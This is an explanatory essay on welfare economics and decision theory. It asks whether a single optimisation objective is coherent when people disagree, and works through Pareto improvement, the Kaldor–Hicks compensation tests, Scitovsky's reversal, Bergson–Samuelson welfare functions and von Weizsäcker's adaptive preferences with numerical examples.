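# Can optimising a single objective be coherent when people disagree about what counts as improvement?

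## What do optimising, improving and being coherent mean?

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the American economist and artificial intelligence pioneer Herbert Simon held that anyone who works out a course of action for "changing existing situations into preferred ones" is designing. According to Huppatz (2015), in *Revisiting Herbert Simon's 'Science of Design'*, design theorists have long treated the book as seminal, particularly those who wanted the most inclusive definition of a designer. By Simon's definition, a doctor who picks a treatment is designing, and so is a ministry that drafts a tax or a company that trains an AI system to score higher on some measure, because each is trying to improve an existing situation.

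The definition leaves open who does the preferring, when they do it (before the change, just after it, or years later), and by what standard. According to a post from the Transdisciplinary Design programme at Parsons, the New York design school, "better" can mean easier, faster, cheaper or even more expensive, "depending on who's defining it", and the preferred situation may already have come and gone. These gaps are harmless if everyone concerned would fill them in the same way, but otherwise an instruction to optimise has no definite target until somebody picks one. Whether optimising a single objective then makes sense depends largely on what one means by optimising, improving and making sense.

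### States, preferences and objectives

A *state* is a way things could be, described fully enough for someone to judge it. Economists often describe options as bundles of goods, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. So the description has to include what the goods will be used for. States should also exclude one another, because otherwise it can be unclear what is being compared. A person who says she prefers having a dog to having a cat may mean one pet instead of the other, or she may already own a cat and be thinking of adding a dog.

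A *preference* is a comparison of two states from the point of view of a person or group. The same logic applies to judgements that claim to be impersonal, such as "the more equal distribution is better". In either case, the *evaluator* is the person, group or principle whose ranking supplies the comparison.

An *objective* is a function, call it u, that gives each state one number. It represents an evaluator's preferences when the numbers fall in the same order as the states:

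A is preferred to B if and only if u(A) > u(B).

Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so doubling or cubing them all doesn't change the preferences they represent. Preferences can be represented by such a function only if they are *complete* and *transitive*. Complete means that for any two states, the evaluator judges either that one is better or that they are equally good. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. For a finite list of states, these two conditions are also sufficient.

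To *optimise* is to search the available states for the one with the highest number or, where that is too hard, to keep moving to states with higher numbers. Simon illustrates this with the diet problem, which Donald Schön, a theorist of professional practice, discusses in his chapter of Howard's *Varieties of Thinking* (1990). The planner has a list of foods with their prices and nutritional contents, and can vary the quantities. The objective is the negative of the diet's cost, so cheaper diets score higher. The diet must stay within 2,000 calories a day, supply minimum amounts of vitamins and minerals, and include rutabaga no more than once a week. Linear programming, a standard mathematical method, finds the cheapest diet that meets these conditions, even when the list of foods is enormous.

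The interesting decisions all came before the calculation, which probably nobody would dispute. Somebody decided to minimise cost and to count flavour only for rutabaga. Schön's complaint is roughly that Simon's model takes the framing of the problem, including the criteria, as given and treats design as a decision inside one mind, whereas "actual designing is usually a social process" in which people pit different framings against each other. Schön adds that designers often reframe the problem after learning from early attempts, so the criteria may change as they work.

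I don't think this makes optimisation useless, and Schön does not claim that it does.

He accepts that well-formed problems do occur, mostly late in a project, once people have settled on a framing. If he is right, people more often arrive at a single objective than start with one, and in some disputes they may never reach one.

### A school and three groups

Suppose a school is now in state P. It could move to E, with more exam teaching, or to W, with a wider curriculum, but not to both. Three groups have a stake in the school, and each gives every state a utility out of 10.

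| | P (present school) | E (more exam teaching) | W (wider curriculum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Group 3 | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Each row is a good objective. A head teacher who used only one of the three rows would know what to do, but each row would lead to a different decision.

Group 1's row might give only a ranking, with E first, P second and W last, but utilities can also measure strength of preference. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, worked out how to do this using gambles. On their approach, group 1's score of 6 for P means that the group is indifferent between keeping the present school for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of E and a 40% chance of W. Group 2's score of 5 for E means that it is indifferent between E and a fair coin toss between W and P. Numbers of this kind form an interval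 scale, like degrees Celsius. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, but differences can be compared, so for group 1 the step from W up to P (six points) is bigger than the step from P up to E (four points).

Because the unit is arbitrary, we can't yet compare numbers between rows. If we multiplied all of group 3's numbers by ten, they would describe the same preferences, including those over gambles, but its score of 100 for P would dominate any total. The table avoids this only by the convention that each group's worst state gets 0 and its best gets 10. Adding up the columns on that basis assumes that every group has equally much at stake. But group 3 might have mild tastes while group 1 consists of parents whose children's careers depend on exam results, and we couldn't learn this from the groups' choices between gambles.

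The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences counts the difficulty of comparing happiness between persons as a problem for any view of welfare that relies on such comparisons, though it adds that recent work on measuring happiness and life satisfaction has challenged this. So the comparison may not be hopeless, but it is an extra assumption, and anyone who takes a weighted sum of the rows has made it. (Majority voting does without it, at the risk of going round in circles.)

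### Improvement from what, and by whose standard

"Change" and "development" describe what happened, while "progress" also evaluates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) makes this distinction for science, explaining that to call the step from stage A to stage B progress is to say that B is better than A "relative to some standards or criteria". A heavily cited paper has changed its field, but the citations are no evidence of progress if it moved the field in the wrong direction.

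Improvement therefore relates a present state, another state and a standard. By group 2's standard, E is an improvement on P. If the school were already at W, moving to E would be a decline by the same standard. If the school starts from P but group 3 judges, E is the worst available state. The claim that the exam-teaching plan is an improvement is therefore incomplete until the speaker specifies the starting state and whose standard applies.

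Someone can accept this three-part structure without thinking that all standards are equally good. If she believes that only one standard is correct, she uses that standard as the third part every time, and has to justify that choice to people who use other standards.

The phrase "preferred state" is also ambiguous. It can mean a fixed end point, a full ranking of states, or only a direction of change. In the encyclopedia entry on scientific progress, a traveller bound for San Francisco measures progress by the distance still to go, while one who wants to get as far from home as possible measures it by the distance from Helsinki. Someone who wants to become a better and better pianist compares her playing with her own earlier playing, and needs no idea of a perfect pianist to do so. The two travellers' measures determine each other only if there is just one route, because otherwise a person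 can get far from Helsinki without getting any closer to San Francisco.

Governors who want to copy an admired school have a fixed end point in mind. A row of the table is a full ranking, which contains more information because it orders every pair of states, including pairs that the governors' model doesn't rank. Teachers who ask only for "more music than now" have a direction, which lets them judge the next step but not when to stop. People therefore have to agree on different things in each case. Two groups can want the same next step for years while having different end points, and they can also share an end point but disagree about which half-finished version of it is better.

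### Disputes about value and doubts about fact

The school table shows a dispute between people, but a single person can be similarly divided. Someone choosing between architects' designs for a building may care about cost, sustainability, looks and fire safety, which may each rank the designs differently. The comparison between a divided person and a divided city goes back to Plato. Formally, the two cases look alike. If its three rows were relabelled "exam results", "breadth" and "stability", the school table could describe one undecided head teacher.

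A person's ranking may also change over ten years. The encyclopedia entry on preferences lists imitation, parental influence and habit among the explanations researchers have offered. The standards of institutions such as science have changed too, so a historian who asks whether an old theory was a step forward has to decide whether to judge it by the standards of its time or by a standard meant to apply to every period.

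Uncertainty about facts can look like any of these. Suppose group 1 favours E because it believes exam teaching gets more pupils into university, and group 2 puts W first because it doubts this. The two groups may share a standard, and good data could lead them to the same ranking. A rough test is whether the disagreement would remain if everybody had the same information and reasoned without mistakes. Here, a ranking is *contested* when evaluators disagree about it and none of them is making an evident mistake of fact or logic.

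A similar distinction applies when one evaluator cannot say which of two options she prefers. Her preferences may already be complete, in which case more information or reflection would reveal the answer. They may instead have a gap that she could fill in several ways, with nothing yet determining which. Or she may be unable to fill the gap at all, because the considerations on each side cannot be compared on a common basis. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Ignorance is the natural explanation in the first case, but a person could know everything about pyramids and pandas and still be unable to say which option she prefers.

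The test can be hard to apply because most real disagreements mix facts and values, and when someone changes her mind, it is often unclear, even to her, whether her beliefs or her values changed. The distinction still matters because an optimiser can handle uncertainty about facts without changing its objective, by weighting each possible outcome by its probability. But knowing the probability that exam teaching raises university admissions does not settle whose row the head teacher should use.

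### Three senses of "coherent"

People who ask whether optimising one objective for the school is coherent may be asking different questions, and the answer to one can be "yes" while the answer to another is "no".

They may want to know whether the preferences are *representable by one objective*. This is a formal question of whether the preferences are complete and transitive. Every row of the table meets both conditions, but it is much less clear that the school as a whole does, because the table has no row for the school.

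They may instead be asking whether acting on the preferences is *self-defeating*. The stock example is a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She takes A to a dealer, who offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She accepts each time and ends up with A again, 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump, and the idea goes back to Ramsey. It works only if she will always pay for the next swap, whatever has happened before, and a collector who spotted the pattern might simply leave. Circular preferences like hers are also not representable, so they are incoherent in both senses. Preferences that merely have gaps may fail to be representable without being self-defeating. The person stuck between the pyramids and the panda has no single objective, but it does not follow that a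 dealer could take her money.

Finally, the question may be whether the objective is *justifiable to those affected*. Suppose that the head teacher adopts group 1's row as the school's objective. It is complete and transitive, and it is not vulnerable to a money pump. The school moves to E and stays there. Members of group 3, who have gone from their best state to their worst, can still ask why the school should use group 1's numbers, and the consistency of those numbers does not answer their question. Conversely, if all three groups freely agreed that the school should alternate between E and W, its conduct would seem erratic to an observer trying to infer a ranking of the three states from it, but nobody in the school would have grounds to complain that the arrangement had been forced on them.

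## When does a change count as an improvement if some people lose by it?

In the 1930s this question threatened economists' standing as advisers. Many of them, following Arthur Pigou at Cambridge, had recommended policies on the ground that they raised total satisfaction, which meant weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics objected that nobody had a scientific way to make that comparison. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, a history of the debate, Roy Harrod replied that if Robbins was right, economists could not even recommend the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain, because landowners lost by it. Several economists then looked for a way to judge whether a change was an improvement without making comparisons between people or agreeing on an ideal society.

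### Changes that nobody loses by

The least controversial candidate comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one evaluator better off and none worse off. If uᵢ(X) is the number that evaluator i gives to state X, then B is a Pareto improvement on A if

uᵢ(B) ≥ uᵢ(A) for every i, and uᵢ(B) > uᵢ(A) for at least one i.

Each comparison uses only one person's or group's numbers, so it doesn't matter whether a point for group 1 is worth the same as a point for group 3. A state is *Pareto optimal* if no available change would be a Pareto improvement.

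In the school example, the moves work out as follows.

| Move | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|
| P (present school) to E (more exam teaching) | Groups 1 and 2 | Group 3 |
| P to W (wider curriculum) | Group 2 | Groups 1 and 3 |
| E to W | Groups 2 and 3 | Group 1 |

Reversing a move swaps its winners and losers, so none of the six possible moves passes the test. All three states are Pareto optimal, so the test does not help the head teacher choose between them.

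The school is not unusual in this. Hicks pointed out in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939) that under private enterprise any ordinary change in economic policy changes prices, which benefits people on one side of the market and harms those on the other. He also stressed that an economy has an indefinite number of optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth. A society in which one man owns nearly everything can be Pareto optimal if every way of helping the others would make him worse off.

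The criterion ranks neither P above E nor E above P, so it does not itself favour the status quo. The bias comes from the rule that only Pareto improvements may go ahead. Under that rule, a school that starts at P or E stays there, although two of the three groups prefer W to E. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), saw no reason to confine society to changes that injure nobody "unless the status quo is to be sanctified on ethical grounds". Such grounds may exist, since people have made plans around what they have and may have a right to some of it, but anyone who relies on them has already taken an ethical position on the starting point.

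Even when Pareto improvements are available, they may not settle what to do. Arrow gives the example of a tax on a single commodity. Abolishing the tax and redistributing income suitably could make everyone better off, but many redistributions would do this, and people will disagree about which to choose. Society therefore needs some further principle before it can act.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

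Nicholas Kaldor answered Harrod in 1939 with a weaker test. By *Kaldor's test*, a change is an improvement if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. Suppose that repealing a tariff is worth £100 to consumers and costs landlords £60. Consumers could pay the landlords £60 and still be £40 better off, so the repeal passes the test even if they pay nothing. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes Kaldor's view that whether the landlords should actually be compensated was a political question, on which an economist, as an economist, could hardly give an opinion.

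Hicks took up the idea in the same year. He compared the preferences of different people to thermometers that work on different principles. An investigator can substitute a thermometer of his own, which Hicks thought unscientific, or average the readings, which requires weights that nobody has a good reason to choose. Kaldor's test seemed to avoid both problems. Hicks's 1939 paper states only the compensation form. The slightly different version now called the *Hicks test* counts a change as an improvement if the losers could not profitably bribe the gainers to give it up.

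Kaldor's own example may not pass. Irwin and Chepeliev (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, modelled the repeal using a detailed picture of the British economy in 1841. According to a VoxEU column of the same title, repeal lowered the welfare of the top 10% of earners by about 1% to 2% and raised that of the bottom 90% by about 0.5%. If those figures are percentages of each group's income, and the top tenth received more than a third of all income, then even the lower estimate of their loss is larger than everyone else's gain, and the gainers could not have compensated them. Many people would still call repeal an improvement because the losers were rich, but that is a judgement about distribution of the kind Kaldor wanted to leave out.

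The Oxford economist Ian Little worried about the opposite case, in which a change makes the poor poorer and the rich so much richer that they could more than compensate the poor, and they choose not to. The change passes Kaldor's test, but Little doubted that many people would agree it had increased the community's wealth. One reply is to make the gainers compensate the losers. The change and the payments together are then an ordinary Pareto improvement, measured from what people had at the start. Without the payments, anyone who calls the change an improvement has to explain why the losers should care that they could have been compensated.

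Hicks recognised this difficulty, writing that progress without compensation had "accumulated a roll of victims". In 1941 he suggested that applying the test consistently would benefit nearly everyone in the long run, because the losers from one reform would gain from others. That may be true where gains and losses fall more or less at random. But Little pointed out that nothing guarantees it, and people with little wealth or the wrong skills could lose repeatedly.

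Compensation also assumes that the losers would accept something in exchange for their loss. If members of group 3 merely find exam teaching inconvenient, a grant for music lessons might satisfy them. If they think it betrays the purpose of education, there may be no sum they would accept, in which case the move to E fails Kaldor's test as well as Pareto's. So Kaldor's test goes beyond the Pareto criterion only when the losers would accept something the gainers can supply. The amount they would accept depends on their wealth as well as on how much they mind the loss, so a poor family may accept a few hundred pounds when a rich family would refuse the same sum for the same loss.

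### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found a logical problem that remains even if everyone accepts hypothetical compensation. He considered a model with two people and two goods, and a change that produces more of one good and less of the other. In the example below, an economy can produce either 11 cheeses (state A) or 17 bottles of wine (state B). Person 1 gets 0.75 units of utility from each cheese and 1 from each bottle, while person 2 gets 1 from each cheese and 0.4 from each bottle.

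| | Person 1's share | Person 2's share | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, as it is | 8 cheeses | 3 cheeses | (6, 3) |
| A, redistributed | 4 cheeses | 7 cheeses | (3, 7) |
| B, as it is | 2 bottles | 15 bottles | (2, 6) |
| B, redistributed | 7 bottles | 10 bottles | (7, 4) |

In the move from A to B, person 2 rises from 3 to 6 and person 1 falls from 6 to 2. But person 2 could then give person 1 five bottles, which would produce (7, 4), and both prefer that to the (6, 3) they had in A. So B is an improvement on A by Kaldor's test.

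Person 1 gains and person 2 loses in the move from B back to A. Person 1 could give person 2 four cheeses, producing (3, 7), which both prefer to the (2, 6) they had in B. So A is an improvement on B by the same test. The argument uses only the order of each person's own numbers.

The contradiction arises because the test compares how people actually share the goods in the old state with how they could share them in the new one. Cheese suits person 2 better than person 1, but person 1 has most of it in state A. In state B, most of the wine belongs to person 2, who doesn't much like it. Each state therefore counts as an improvement on the other, because the test allows for its goods going to the person they suit better. A planner who acted on the test would switch between cheese and wine indefinitely, much like the stamp collector. The test is therefore incoherent in two senses, since no single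 objective can represent its verdicts and acting on them is self-defeating.

Scitovsky proposed a double test to avoid this contradiction. B is better than A only if some redistribution of B's goods would make everybody better off than in A, and no redistribution of A's goods would make everybody better off than in B. B must therefore pass both Kaldor's test and Hicks's. Neither state in the example passes the double test, so it avoids the contradiction but doesn't rank the two states.

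Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, showed that the double test is not transitive either, so it can lead to inconsistent judgements even when used consistently. Adding a state C is enough to show this. In C there are only 10 cheeses. Person 1 has 3 and person 2 has 7, which gives utilities of (2.25, 7).

- C is better than B. Both people are better off in C, and no division of the wine could match it, because person 2 would need 17.5 bottles to reach a utility of 7.
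- A is better than C. A's 11 cheeses could go 4 to person 1 and 7 to person 2, or be split so that both get slightly more than in C. C's 10 cheeses cannot match the 8 and 3 that people have in A.
- A and B remain unranked, as before.

A committee that started at B could therefore move to C and then to A, with each move passing the test, although a direct move from B to A would fail it. Over the two steps, person 2's utility rises from 6 to 7 and then falls to 3.

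Paul Samuelson traced the trouble to judging a state by one particular division of its goods. The 17 bottles would be a Pareto improvement on A if divided 7 and 10, but cannot be ranked against A if divided 2 and 15. In 1950 he proposed comparing all possible divisions, so that B's goods are better only if, for every division of A's goods, some division of B's would be better for everyone. This test avoids the reversal and the broken chain, but it can seldom rank two states, and it cannot rank the cheese against the wine. It also does not answer Little's objection, since it ranks 11 cheeses above 10 even if person 2 actually gets 3 of the 11 and would have had 7 of the 10. In *Kaldor on Welfare*, Graaff (1989) concluded that Kaldor's test is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency. That seems right, and calling a change efficient claims less than saying it makes society better off.

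These problems carry over to practice because cost-benefit analysis usually applies Kaldor's idea in money. An analyst estimates the most that each gainer would pay for a change and the least that each loser would accept, and approves the change if the gainers' total exceeds the losers'. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law describes an example that Robin Boadway published in 1974, in which two people share fixed quantities of goods in two different ways, both Pareto optimal. The move from the first division to the second passes the test, and so does the move back. This happens because relative prices change, which alters what the same sum of money is worth to each person. The method is much safer for a small project that hardly affects prices, though the analyst still counts each pound equally, whoever gains or loses it.

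### A ranking supplied from outside

Samuelson and Abram Bergson, who were then both at Harvard, drew a different lesson. They agreed with Robbins that choosing between Pareto optimal states requires a value judgement, but they thought economists could still work out what follows from one. Bergson, writing under his earlier surname, introduced the tool for this in Burk (1938), in *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics*. A *Bergson–Samuelson social welfare function* takes everybody's utilities and returns one number for society:

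W = W(u₁, u₂, ..., uₙ).

Usually W rises whenever somebody becomes better off and nobody becomes worse off, so every Pareto improvement counts as an improvement. W can otherwise take almost any form. A utilitarian adds up people's utilities, perhaps with weights, while a follower of the philosopher John Rawls may look only at the person who is worst off. Any function that gives every state a number produces a complete and transitive ranking, so Scitovsky's reversal cannot occur.

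For the school, such a function would provide the table's missing row. The simplest choice is a weighted sum of the three groups' utilities.

| Weights for groups 1, 2 and 3 | P | E | W | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 15 | 17 | W |
| 2, 1, 1 | 22 | 25 | 17 | E |
| 1, 1, 2 | 26 | 15 | 24 | P |

Equal weights select group 2's favourite state. Doubling group 1's weight moves the school to E, and doubling group 3's keeps it at P. Every group can therefore find weights that select its favourite state, and none of those weights is absurd. Group 1, for instance, could reasonably argue that it has twice as much at stake as the others. Comparing only the worst-off group in each state doesn't settle the choice, because every state gives some group a zero, and that tie results from how the table was scaled.

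Part of the argument over weights may be factual. Little held that comparisons of satisfaction between people are ordinary empirical judgements, for example that a pound means more to a poor man than to a rich one. Ng also defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. If they are right, research could in principle show how much each group stands to gain or lose. It would not show whether a small loss to people who are already badly off should outweigh a larger gain to others, and the groups could disagree about that without anyone making a mistake.

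Samuelson did not claim otherwise. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, quote his remark that "any possible opinion is admissible" in choosing the function, and they conclude that it was useless for making policy decisions because its shape was left open. But they reject the widespread belief that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns general rules for turning individual rankings into a social one, had shown that no acceptable function of this kind could exist. They also think that theories of fair allocation can give the function some content. Their example is a criterion that Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler published in 1978, which measures each person's position by the amount of some reference bundle of goods that she would find as good as what she has. It uses only each person's own preferences, so nobody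 has to compare utilities directly.

In the cheese and wine economy, the choice of reference good doesn't affect how states A and B rank, but it does affect who counts as worse off in A. In state A, person 1 has 8 cheeses and person 2 has 3. In state B, person 1 has 2 bottles of wine, worth about 2.7 cheeses to her, and person 2 has 15 bottles, worth 6 cheeses to him. If society gives priority to whoever has least, A is better than B when measured in cheeses, because 3 is more than 2.7. A is also better when measured in bottles. But person 1's 8 cheeses in A are worth 6 bottles to her, while person 2's 3 cheeses are worth 7.5 bottles to him, so person 2 is worse off when measured in cheeses and person 1 is worse off when measured in bottles. If the government had a little extra to give away in A, it would go to person 2 under the cheese measure and to person 1 under the bottle measure.

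People who disagreed about exam teaching and music can still disagree about the weights in a Bergson–Samuelson function, about priority for the worst off, or about the reference bundle. Specifying the function is still some progress. In *Abram Bergson*, a memoir published by the National Academies Press, Samuelson credits his friend with clarifying how to distinguish ethical value judgements from testable empirical relations. Someone who approves a reform by Kaldor's test may not notice that she has made an ethical judgement, but someone who writes down weights of 2, 1 and 1 is unlikely to miss it, and so are groups 2 and 3. If the head teacher picks those weights alone, however, the members of group 3 can make the same complaint as when she adopted group 1's row, since the school moves to E either way.

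## Can there be improvement when preferences change along with the state?

Suppose the head teacher moves the school to E despite group 3's objections, and five years later asks all three groups to fill in the table again. By then group 3 has got used to exam teaching. It originally scored P at 10 and E at 0, but now scores E at 10 and P at 4. The move was the worst possible one by group 3's old scores, but an improvement by its new ones. Economists who apply the Pareto criterion, the compensation tests or a Bergson–Samuelson function take each person's preferences as given, so none of these methods determines which set of scores to use.

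In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares judging an economy by preferences that change with it to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks economists kept assuming fixed preferences because they saw no other way to judge an economy by what its members want. But someone who knew how the rod's length changed might still be able to measure with it, and since 1971 he has been trying to work out which kinds of preference change would still let economists judge improvement.

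### Tastes that follow circumstances

In his model, a state is a *basket*, meaning the quantities of goods that one person consumes. If she keeps consuming basket x for long enough, her tastes settle, and he calls these settled tastes the preferences *induced* by x. In the simplest version this takes one period, so yesterday's basket induces today's tastes.

Someone used to A may prefer A to B, although she would prefer B to A if she were used to B. If she compared the two directly, she would stay where she was in either case, which would leave no room for improvement. Von Weizsäcker instead asks whether she could get from A to B through a series of smaller changes, each of which she would prefer at the time, and whether a similar series leads back. If there is a route to B but none back, he is willing to call B better.

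He calls such a route an *improvement sequence*, meaning a list of baskets in which the person prefers each basket to the one before, judging by the tastes that the earlier basket induced. The definition is fairly realistic because she doesn't have to foresee what she will want three steps later. *A note on endogenous preferences and adaptive economizing* (Day, 1986), which began as a discussion of von Weizsäcker's idea, even suggests that fully optimal behaviour over time is impossible in principle, so that people have to rely on approximate and local reasoning.

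Preferences are *adaptive* if the following holds for any two baskets x and y:

if a person used to x prefers y to x, then she also prefers y to x once she is used to y.

Von Weizsäcker gives the example of a Berliner who would rather live in Paris and is even more certain of it after moving there. Fixed preferences meet the condition trivially, so the traditional theory is a special case of this one.

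Two people with only A and B to choose from show what the condition rules out. The first always prefers wherever she is. Her preferences are adaptive, because the condition applies only when someone prefers a basket she doesn't have, and she never does. No improvement sequence starts from either place, so no such sequence can lead her back to where she began. The second always prefers the other place. She moves from A to B, gets used to B, and moves back to A. Each move is an improvement by her own standard, yet she ends up where she began. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker 2005) calls tastes like hers "anti-adaptive". A dealer could charge her for every move, as with the stamp collector. A chapter of von Weizsäcker's 2024 book, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences*, suggests that adaptive preferences have survival value because people who have them are harder to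 exploit.

### Two theorems and the conditions they need

Adaptive preferences alone do not prevent circles. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with three baskets, whose pattern matches the three rows of the school table. Suppose the head teacher's own ranking depends on the state of the school, so that she ranks the states as group 1 does at P, as group 2 does at E, and as group 3 does at W.

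| School now at | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (present school) | E | P | W |
| E (more exam teaching) | W | E | P |
| W (wider curriculum) | P | W | E |

Her preferences are adaptive. At P she prefers E to P, and she still does once she is used to E. The same is true of the moves from E to W and from W to P. Each row is also a consistent ranking. Yet she will take the school from P to E, then to W, then back to P, and approve of every move.

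Von Weizsäcker's first theorem gives conditions that exclude this. With two goods, improvement sequences never return to their starting point if preferences are adaptive and meet three further conditions:

- *Continuity*: if someone prefers y to x, a small enough change in the baskets or in her tastes does not reverse the preference.
- *Non-satiation*: she always prefers more of every good.
- *Regularity*: draw a curve through all the baskets that she likes exactly as much as x, and then draw the corresponding curve for different tastes. The two curves either coincide or meet only at x.

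With more than two goods, he needs an extended version of regularity. If x, y and z form an improvement sequence, some mixture of x and z must be able to replace y as the middle step, so that big detours are never necessary. None of this helps the head teacher, who has three separate options that can't be mixed.

The proof is long, but there is a shortcut that shows why the result is plausible. Suppose that we can compare a person's satisfaction before and after her tastes change, and that any basket satisfies her most when she is used to it. Each step of an improvement sequence then raises her satisfaction when she gets the new basket, and getting used to it can only raise it further. She finishes more satisfied than she began, so she cannot be back at the start with her old tastes. The shortcut compares satisfaction across two sets of tastes, much as Pigou's followers compared it across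 people. The full theorem avoids the comparison, and regularity is part of the price. (In a version of the model where tastes change continuously, von Weizsäcker has not managed to avoid a stronger assumption, roughly that a person's satisfaction with an unchanging basket never falls as she gets used to it.)

His second theorem runs in the other direction and uses a different list of conditions. Regularity is no longer on it. Suppose that preferences are continuous and non-satiated and that no improvement sequence is circular. Suppose also that a person who faces the same prices with the same budget for long enough always ends up buying the same basket, whatever tastes she started with. Then there is a continuous function V such that

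V(y) > V(x) if and only if some improvement sequence leads from x to y.

It also follows that her preferences are adaptive. Like an ordinary fixed utility function, V ranks every pair of baskets and predicts what she will buy in the long run, although her tastes at any moment may disagree with it. A single objective can therefore represent a person with changing tastes, which is the first of the three senses of coherence. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) summarises the two theorems by saying that improvement sequences are free of circles "if and only if" preferences are adaptive. As the example of the head teacher shows, this equivalence depends on the other conditions.

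### Coffee and tea

Von Weizsäcker illustrates the theory with a person who consumes two goods, here coffee and tea. Let z be the ratio of coffee to tea that she buys, p the price of coffee relative to tea, and w an average of her past ratios in which recent ones count most. Her demand is

z = b · w^μ · p^(−1/γ).

μ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures the force of habit, and tastes are fixed when it is 0. A higher γ makes her less willing to substitute one drink for the other when prices change. The example uses von Weizsäcker's values, μ = ½ and γ = 2, and sets b = 1 for simplicity, so z is the square root of w/p.

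If the two drinks cost the same and she is used to equal amounts, she keeps buying equal amounts. If coffee then falls to half the price of tea, her ratio of coffee to tea rises at first to 1.41. But drinking more coffee raises w, which makes her want still more, until the ratio settles at 2. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly the ratio responds to the relative price. In the long run, habit doubles it from ½ to 1.

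A utility function that produces this demand for c coffees and t teas is

U = 1 / (w/c + 1/t).

We can compare three weekly baskets: A has 4 coffees and 4 teas, M has 8 coffees and 3 teas, and B has 20 coffees and 2 teas. The numbers can be compared only within a row, because each row represents different tastes.

| Used to | Utility of A (4, 4) | Utility of M (8, 3) | Utility of B (20, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
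| A | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.82 |
| M | 1.09 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Someone used to A prefers A to B, and someone used to B prefers B to A, so comparing the two directly doesn't settle which is better. But a person who starts at A will accept M, and once she is used to M she will accept B. For these values, V ranks baskets by the product c × t, which is 16 for A, 24 for M and 40 for B. She never accepts a change that lowers this product, so no series of changes she accepts can take her from B back to A.

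A person used to c coffees and t teas can prefer a new basket (c′, t′) only if its product c′t′ is bigger than ct. She has w = c/t. For any basket, the sum w/c′ + 1/t′ is at least 2√(w/(c′t′)), and the two are equal for her present basket. If c′t′ were no bigger than ct, the sum would therefore be at least as large as it is now, and her utility would be no higher.

V represents only where she could end up through a series of steps that she accepts, not how much she enjoys anything. It ranks B above A even while she is used to A and would turn B down.

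### Does the function measure welfare?

The term "adaptive preferences" usually has a more negative meaning. The philosopher Jon Elster took his version from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raised a related worry about people who have lived with severe deprivation for so long that they no longer want, or no longer complain about lacking, what others regard as basic. A planner who goes by these people's preferences will judge their deprivation more favourably because it has lowered their hopes.

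Von Weizsäcker's theory gives a partial answer. Suppose rationing forces someone from B to A. After a while she prefers A to B, by 2.00 to 1.82, and would say she does not want her old life back. V still ranks B higher, because from A she would accept M and then B, so her present contentment does not settle which is better. But this ranking depends on there being a series of steps she would accept. Sen and Nussbaum would want to condemn serious deprivation even if there were none, and for that they need a standard that does not come from her preferences.

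The theory also has the opposite problem, since people can slide into a bad life by steps that they accept. Von Weizsäcker relies on his *Improvement Axiom* to treat the end of an improvement sequence as better than its beginning. He assumes that people who must choose between keeping a basket permanently and following an improvement sequence that starts from it will choose the sequence, provided they don't expect to return to the start. He regards this as a weak assumption. In a 2014 comment, *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Christoph Vanberg finds it plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but much less so for alcohol and tobacco. If the first good in the table above were whisky, the arithmetic would be the same, and 20 glasses a week would still count as better than 4.

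Vanberg adds that the axiom brings in a new kind of preference. Under it, people compare whole futures, whereas in the rest of the theory they compare baskets at one moment. Once people can compare whole futures, it isn't obvious why an economist should want a ranking of single baskets.

He also objects to what a planner might do with V. If V shows what is truly better for a person, someone at A who refuses B is mistaken about her interests, and the planner could impose B, as a parent makes a child practise the piano. One of von Weizsäcker's own examples of habit is close to this, since the kings of Prussia had to persuade or force their subjects to eat potatoes, which the subjects later preferred. Yet von Weizsäcker also says that a free person's choice is legitimate simply because it is hers. Vanberg replies that if this is what matters, nobody needs to know which basket is truly better,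 and the argument for letting people choose holds whether or not their preferences are adaptive.

Vanberg seems right about a planner who skips the intermediate steps. His objection is weaker against a planner who offers M this year and B the next, because the person agrees to each step. But then her agreement is most of the justification, and V adds only the assurance that the steps will not return her to an earlier state.

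It is also disputed whether preferences are in fact adaptive. Von Weizsäcker cites studies of consumer demand in which people who bought more of something in the past go on to want more of it. He also argues that institutions could not be as stable as they are unless preferences were adaptive. The first argument is better because, as Vanberg says, institutions change all the time, and theories that don't assume adaptive preferences could explain the stability they do have.

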